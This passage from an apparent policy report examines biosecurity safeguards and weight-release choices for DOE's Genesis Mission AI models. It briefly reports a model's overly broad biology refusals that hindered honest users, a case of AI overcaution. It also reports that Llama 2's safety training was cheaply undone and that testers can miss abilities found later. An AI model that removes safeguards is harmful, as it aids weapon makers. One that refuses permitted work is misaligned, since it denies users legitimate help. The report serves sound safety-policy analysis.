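Sceptics worry about restricting data to prevent dangers that may never appear. The National Academies offered a compromise in a 2025 report, which *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) summarises. The government would name warning signs in advance and act if they appeared, rather than impose blanket restrictions now. This would be less burdensome, but someone would have to keep monitoring for the signs.

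#### Refusals and filters

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. Such safeguards also hinder honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions sent users of the earlier Fable 5 to a weaker model.

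On the Platform, a plant scientist asking about a crop virus could therefore get worse answers than a physicist asking about magnets. DOE could arrange fuller access for biologists it has vetted, as it does with other sensitive tools. But filters on a language model don't prevent misuse of a design model, so a team that connects the two needs to check the sequences that come out as well as the questions that go in.

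#### Screening DNA orders

To use a DNA sequence designed by a model, an attacker needs the physical DNA. Most researchers order DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening can catch an attacker whichever model produced the design, including models that no American agency has tested.

The main weakness of DNA screening is that it has relied on resemblance to known hazards. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which AI design tools produced variants of dangerous proteins that existing screening missed. The researchers told the companies privately before publishing, and updated software detected the variants much more reliably. This was a good way to handle such a flaw, but screening will need repeated updates as design tools improve. Chan and colleagues want screening to consider what a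 sequence probably does as well as what it resembles. They also want companies to share information about suspicious orders, and makers of desktop DNA machines to build screening into the equipment.

The Genesis challenge on biological threats includes better screening, and NIST, the federal standards agency, is responsible for the method of verifying it. The mission directly funds few other safeguards against its own products.

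#### Reviewing the research itself

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research covers experiments. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful, until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing rules on risky research and 90 days to replace the framework for DNA screening. The office missed both deadlines, so a team should check which rules are in force before it starts work or orders DNA. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

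The order's definition fits laboratory work better than computational work. A Genesis team that trains a model on virus data but never handles a virus may fall outside it. The team would probably fall within it if an automated laboratory made the model's designs and those designs could strengthen a pathogen. The 2024 policy that the order set out to replace encouraged but did not require institutions to review computer models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This gap matters for a programme meant to connect models to laboratories, because the best time for a review is before the team trains the model.

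### Who tests the Platform's models

The Platform offers commercial models and models that its own teams build. Developers test the commercial ones, sometimes with federal help. The main federal body involved is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It studies leading models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with biological and chemical weapons. It has worked through voluntary agreements with developers and has no general power to stop a model's release.

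Outsiders see little of this work. One of Anthropic's system cards lists biological "red teaming with the CAISI" among its tests, meaning that the centre's staff tried to get dangerous help from the model. NNSA does the equivalent testing for nuclear questions. DOE and ten of its laboratories also joined an interagency group on testing AI for national security in 2024, so the department has people who know how to do this kind of testing.

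We found no published DOE policy on dual-use biology or chemistry models built by Genesis Mission teams, and DOE hasn't publicly named anyone responsible for testing them. Individual laboratories may have their own reviews, and the ordinary rules on hazardous experiments still apply. But a small university team with a design model could finish a nine-month award without anyone checking whether the model could be misused.

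The Boston trial took up to about 24,000 hours of participants' time (153 people, 39 sessions, four hours a session), so DOE couldn't run one like it for every team. A more practical policy would require every biology and chemistry team to answer a few written questions before training starts, covering whether its data link structures to harm, whether the model proposes new designs and whether it controls equipment. Specialists would then examine the few projects that raise concern, and DOE would reserve large human trials for the language models that thousands of people use through the Platform.

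The Belfer Center at Harvard suggests that the government license private auditors to check frontier models for biological safeguards, using standards from NIST or CAISI. This could provide more testers than the government employs, but auditors would have a reason to be lenient if their clients could switch to a rival. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for standard benchmarks, repeatable uplift trials and secure facilities for the most sensitive tests, all to be ready before a crisis. DOE already has secure laboratories and computers, so it is an obvious host for these facilities, as long as the people who test a model did not build it.

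### Paying for defences as well as tests

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a research scholar at LawAI who used to work at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that if DOE speeds up science, some of the results could be dangerous, such as synthetic biology that reveals a route to a biological weapon. He suggests that DOE use some of Genesis's resources for countermeasures, and for cybersecurity so that intruders can't steal the results.

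The case for countermeasures is strong because they can help even when the tests are wrong. A better vaccine platform helps against a pathogen developed with a model DOE never examined, and against a natural epidemic. Chan and colleagues describe a similar strategy of developing protective technology before the harmful uses mature, for example by giving qualified defenders early access to the best models.

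Countermeasures can't replace testing, though. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so a drug has to be within reach before an attack. Research on countermeasures also needs some of the hazardous data that the proposed tiers would restrict, which adds to the people and computers that need protection.

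The biological threats challenge already covers part of what Sokhansanj wants, including earlier detection, faster design of countermeasures and tracing an outbreak to its source. It is one of 33 challenges, and its share of the funding does not appear to be public. Detection would be a good place to spend more, because doctors can't use a vaccine or an antidote until someone has identified the threat.

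## Choosing between open release and restricted access

Once reviewers have reported what the casting model could do for a weapon maker, DOE still has to decide who gets access to it. It has options besides publishing the weights or withholding them from everyone.

### Five ways to share a model

| Option | Who can inspect and adapt the weights | Who can copy them | Who could misuse the model | Can DOE undo the choice? |
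|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone with suitable hardware, unobserved | No |
| Weights under licence to vetted users | The licensees | The licensees, and anyone who gets a copy from them | A dishonest licensee or a thief | Only if every licensee cooperates and no copy has leaked |
| Hosted model behind an account | The operator | The operator's staff, though a user with enough answers can train an imitation | Account holders, within set limits and with logs | Yes, except for answers already given |
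| Use inside one laboratory | Project staff | Staff who can reach the files | An insider or an intruder | Yes, if nobody has taken a copy |
| Classified use only | Cleared staff who need the model for their work | Administrators of the classified system | A cleared insider or a foreign intelligence service | Yes, but opening it up requires formal declassification |

A licence mainly restrains people who are willing to follow it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language models to approved researchers on non-commercial terms. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the message board 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it couldn't retrieve files that people had already downloaded. If DOE sends weights to dozens of institutions, it should assume those weights could become public at any time.

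DOE can control a hosted model much better than one scientists download, because it can close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Scientists can still adapt a hosted model if the operator retrains it for them, although the operator has to check the data they supply. But hosting needs continued funding. Wilkinson reported on 23 November that DOE was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December. If the money for hosting ran out, every scientist using the hosted model would lose it at once, whereas anyone who had downloaded a model's weights could keep using them.

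DOE can host a model first and publish its weights later, but it can't restrict access to weights it has already published. That is a good reason to start with restricted access when there is little evidence about a model.

### What Section 50404 requires

Congress has limited DOE's freedom to withhold AI models. Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending law of 4 July 2025, gave the department $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, to prepare the laboratories' scientific data and start work on "self-improving" AI models. Under the text reposted by CustomsMobile, the models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud".

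The section does not require publishing weights, using an open licence or serving the general public. It defines the American science cloud as a system of government, academic and private programmes that complies with "applicable legal, regulatory, and privacy standards". A hosted model that approved researchers can query would fit this wording.

DOE has read the section in much the same way. The Department of Energy's *The Transformational AI Models Consortium* (2025) invited laboratories to organise the model building and told them to be ready for teams using open models, proprietary models or both. It used "open-source" to mean any arrangement that furthers openness, and did not prescribe a licence. The department's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) then asked the public how best to provide the models, which suggests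 that DOE did not think the law had already settled the matter.

A model that DOE shouldn't share widely is a harder case, because Congress included no explicit exception for sensitive models and didn't define "scientific community". If DOE used this money for a model of plutonium separation, it would have to rely on the phrase about legal standards to limit access. That phrase is probably enough, since Congress is unlikely to have meant a clause about cloud computing to override export law.

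### Why scientists want the weights

Scientists need to repeat each other's work. A company can change or retire a hosted model, so a researcher who used one for a paper may be unable to rerun the analysis two years later. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists preserving a specific version for years as one reason laboratories may need open weights. Weights alone let others repeat a model's answers, but repeating its training also requires the data. A host that promised to keep old versions running for ten years would meet much of the need without releasing the weights.

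Laboratories also worry about depending on suppliers. According to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 11 companies have promised tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits run out, and hosted models can become unavailable before then, as Anthropic's two newest did in June. A laboratory with its own copy of the weights could have kept working.

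That argument supports giving laboratories the weights, but it doesn't require giving them to everyone else. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the start-up Reflection AI would supply DOE with models that the department could customise for its own data. When this was reported, in May, Reflection had not yet published a frontier open-weight model. Los Alamos likewise runs OpenAI's o3 on its own supercomputer, although OpenAI has never published the weights.

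Competing with China requires publishing models, because universities and companies choose among those they can download. Mark McQuade, chief executive of the San Francisco company Arcee AI, said that the United States had "kind of dropped the ball on open source" (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee AI praises the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax and GLM, and argues that restrictions on foreign models help only a little and that the lasting solution is to build better American ones.

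Arcee has an obvious interest in this argument, since it builds open models and investors value it at more than $1 billion. The need is also less urgent now that Meta has launched Muse Spark Open, released on 15 October, which it calls the most powerful open-weight model from any American company, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Chinese developers can also download and build on an open model published to win users from them.

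Export rules can also encourage publication, because they can make the cautious options between open release and full restriction the most burdensome. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* states that research software remains subject to export controls unless the laboratory makes it open-source. Part 810 likewise excludes published technology. A team that wants to share an unpublished model with 20 vetted foreign partners may therefore face more paperwork than one that lawfully releases it to the public.

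### Why published weights are a permanent risk

Arcee AI promises customers that every model it ships is "permanent and portable". Permanence is an advantage for a hospital that wants a stable tool, but it also means that no one can withdraw a model if someone later finds that it helps people make a toxin.

Some large models can run outside a data centre. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Mint reports that two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can run it. A small group could use such a model in an ordinary office without Meta or the government seeing its questions.

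Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 researchers reported undoing the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, made by Meta, for less than $200. Leaving dangerous data out of training is only a partial remedy, since others later trained Evo 2 on the human virus data its developers had excluded. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, knowing that users could modify the model. The extra training should stop casual misuse, but it is weak protection against someone prepared to retrain the model.

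Testers can also miss abilities that users discover later. In 2022 researchers at Google gave a large language model school mathematics problems along with examples worked out step by step. It solved 57% of the problems, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers. The model was the same in both cases, so anyone who had tested it only with the second kind of example would have badly underestimated it. After such a discovery, the operator of a hosted model can repeat its safety tests and tighten access. Once weights are published, new tests can still show how large the problem is, but the developer can no longer restrict access.

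### Genesis-Science-1

In July 2026 DOE and Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model intended for long scientific computing tasks. Researchers would use it to modernise old code, analyse experiments and run series of simulations, initially in fields such as materials science and energy. Arcee described it as a "trillion-parameter-class" model built on the next generation of its Trinity family, whose largest model has 400 billion parameters. The company will supply the computing and train, evaluate and release the model. DOE's scientists will provide data, set tasks and judge the results.

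#### What may go in

According to Arcee AI (2026), the laboratories may contribute measurements from DOE's research facilities, simulation outputs and logs, collections of materials and chemistry data, and research software. The company particularly wants records of failed runs and compiler errors, which published papers rarely include. All of this material must pass DOE's release review before it enters the programme.

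Anything a laboratory wants to make public goes through a set of checks called release review. A classification review comes first if the subject calls for one. According to NNSA's export guidance, DOE Order 471.7 also requires an export control review before staff release scientific and technical data. Staff must remove controlled unclassified information, which includes export-controlled information, or have it formally decontrolled. The Department of Energy's *Science Technology Risk Matrix* adds that laboratories must have approval steps for restricted research topics.

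Review practices vary by site. At Berkeley Lab, an export specialist in each division checks papers before the laboratory's publication review, according to *Publications and Software Releases*. UCOR is a DOE cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge. Under its *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*, the classification officer makes the decision on sensitive subjects. For UCOR, public release includes posting on a public website, informing Congress and briefing an audience that includes members of the public.

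These checks suit documents better than training data. Reviewers look for information that a rule already controls, but much of the data that could make a biology model dangerous is public and uncontrolled. A set of published virus sequences could pass every check. File-by-file review can also miss files that are harmless separately but harmful together.

#### The five gates

In August DOE widened the project into the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with Genesis-Science-1 as its first model. The Department of Energy (2026) invited organisations to offer existing open-weight models, data for training, or help with adapting models to particular fields, including biology. Would-be contributors describe their material on a website that Argonne runs, without uploading any of it. Applications then pass through five gates:

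1. scientific fit
2. rights and handling
3. expert and evaluation readiness
4. technical integration
5. final program selection

The Department of Energy's portal (2026) describes a review that DOE governs with advice from universities, laboratories and companies. DOE set 14 August as the first deadline for applications to supply basic training data and 28 August for delivery. Two weeks is very little time for five gates and a release review, so the schedule would mainly suit already-cleared data. DOE expects further deadlines every three months.

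All five gates come before the model is trained on the contributed data, so none of them tests the finished model. They help DOE choose contributors, and a reviewer at the second gate could reject a hazardous dataset. DOE also wants contributors to supply evaluations that the model hasn't seen in training. One of these could test whether the model helps with weapons, but the announcements describe evaluations of whether its scientific work is sound and reproducible.

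The mission's modelling team may fill part of the gap. It is creating open benchmarks for robustness, scientific validity and safety, according to the Department of Energy's *Models Team Fact Sheet*. The safety benchmarks could cover dual-use ability, but we found no public document that commits DOE to such a test for Genesis-Science-1 or names an official who could stop the release after a bad result. Arcee is due to conduct the evaluation, and it has strong commercial reasons to release on time.

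#### What the human approvals cover

DOE and Arcee promise that people will approve decisions involving safety, security, publication and the use of resources. Genesis-Science-1 will run approved tools in restricted environments, log its actions and will not have blanket access to DOE's systems. These rules are sensible for an agent working inside a laboratory.

However, they are part of the software around the model, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model with different software and no approvals. The announcement reflects this in general terms when it says that each institution must design and enforce its own controls. Someone trying to make a weapon won't do that, even though a careful university will.

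For the fields named so far, the danger is probably modest. A model that can repair an old Fortran program could help repair a simulation of a reactor or a weapon, but the user would already need to have the program, and commercial models can already do much of this work. The initiative's plans for biology deserve more concern.

As of 24 November 2026, there appeared to be no announcement that Arcee had finished training Genesis-Science-1 or released it. Arcee promised the weights "later this year", along with a technical report and public demonstrations. DOE may still have time to have the finished model tested by people who didn't build it, such as nuclear specialists at NNSA and biology and chemistry specialists at CAISI. It should do so before Arcee publishes anything.

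### How DOE shares its other models

On the Platform, researchers use commercial models through the Model Access Gateway without receiving the weights. DOE also plans a secure catalogue where each model has a card describing it and links to the data and tools behind it. DOE can quickly remove a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but if a team has also published the model elsewhere, it would stay available there.

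NNSA's models are among the most restricted. Only authorised staff can use o3 on the classified Venado machine, and a prototype trained jointly by the three weapons laboratories has no announced public release. As a result, very few people can look for errors. Livermore can check Los Alamos's work, but neither laboratory can show a puzzling result to the thousands of outside researchers who would examine an open model.

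DOE's laboratories published model weights years before the Genesis Mission. In 2022 a team led by Argonne released GenSLMs, language models meant to spot worrying variants of the COVID-19 virus early. They were trained on more than 110 million gene sequences from microbes and then on genomes of the virus. Reviewers would probably ask harder questions about a larger model of that kind today. Berkeley Lab and Meta put the Open Molecules 2025 data online, but Meta required people who wanted its trained models to accept a licence with rules on acceptable use.

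Some releases carry little risk. The Genesis Agent Skills package contains guidance and workflows but no model weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). If DOE finds an error in it, releasing a corrected version will fix most of the problem, because researchers have good reason to update.

### Risk compared with what is already public

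Keeping a model secret achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one. Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with open models, textbooks and commercial tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a method for assessing it in 2024. In July of that year, a Commerce Department agency used the same idea when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

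A fair comparison of open release and restricted access has to include what an adversary could do with the model after downloading it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model scored slightly higher than other open models on some biology tests but stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold, and the company released the originals. DOE could use the same method on Genesis-Science-1 and include Muse Spark Open in the comparison.

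Judging releases only by marginal risk lets danger accumulate, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each developer accepts a model 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already public, ten releases in a row raise the danger by 63%. DOE therefore also needs a fixed limit that applies regardless of what others have published. For example, it could refuse to publish any model that enables untrained people to complete a laboratory task they would otherwise fail.

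### Deciding on three models

A laboratory could combine all this into five steps:

1. List the sources of the training data and confirm that each has passed release review.
2. Test what the model can do, including after retraining by someone trying to misuse it.
3. Check export law for the weights and for the answers.
4. Estimate the marginal risk against the best public alternatives, and check the result against the fixed limit.
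5. Release in stages, starting with the narrowest group that would be useful.

The last step gives outsiders time to find what the laboratory missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that has passed its tests still has a 2% chance of hiding a dangerous ability, and that six months of hosted use would reveal 80% of such abilities. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to about 0.4%, assuming that people are looking for these abilities. A licensed release to vetted users is a poor trial stage because a leak would make the release permanent, so the laboratory should make its final decision before it sends out any copies.

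ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists projects that could produce very different models. Oak Ridge will design quantum magnets with chosen properties, and the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models for research on crops and microbes. The table uses a magnet model like Oak Ridge's, a genome model for crops and microbes, and a fuel-recycling model like the one SHINE and Argonne are developing. The entries are illustrations, not DOE decisions.

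| Step | Magnet model | Genome model | Fuel-recycling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Published measurements and new simulations | Crop and microbe sequences, without viruses that infect people or animals | Argonne's separation programs and a company's process data |
| Capability test | Predictions outside the intended range | Retraining on virus data, then testing | Little needed, since separating fuel is its purpose |
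| Export check | Commerce's rules for the materials concerned | Commerce's rules on pathogens | Specific authorisation for every foreign user |
| Marginal risk | Very small | Small, unless retraining puts it well ahead of public models | Large |
| Release | Public weights | Hosted for six months, then public weights | Accounts for approved users in the United States |

The magnet model needs only one unusual test, in which a reviewer with a clearance tries it under extreme conditions. A materials model trained on a wide range of pressures might predict how a metal behaves inside a weapon, even if its makers only wanted better magnets. If the model predicts poorly under those conditions, the laboratory can publish the weights at once, because a long trial would delay useful science and prevent almost no harm.

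The decision on the genome model is the closest. Suppose the laboratory decides in advance to withhold the weights if the retrained model scores more than ten percentage points above the best public one on a test of hazardous biology. If the public model scores 61% after the same retraining and the new one scores 63%, the laboratory can publish the weights. If a second version trained on human viruses as well scores 80%, the laboratory can host that version for vetted vaccine researchers and publish only the first. The laboratory should keep the test private, as NNSA does with its nuclear questions.

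The fuel-recycling model should stay off public websites even if its science is excellent, because it can design a whole separation plant and few public tools can do that. Staff at partner organisations whom Part 810 allows to see the technology could use the model through accounts that limit the number of questions and block downloads. The team could still publish papers on its methods after release review. If DOE paid for the model under Section 50404, those accounts would be DOE's best basis for claiming that it had provided the model to the scientific community.
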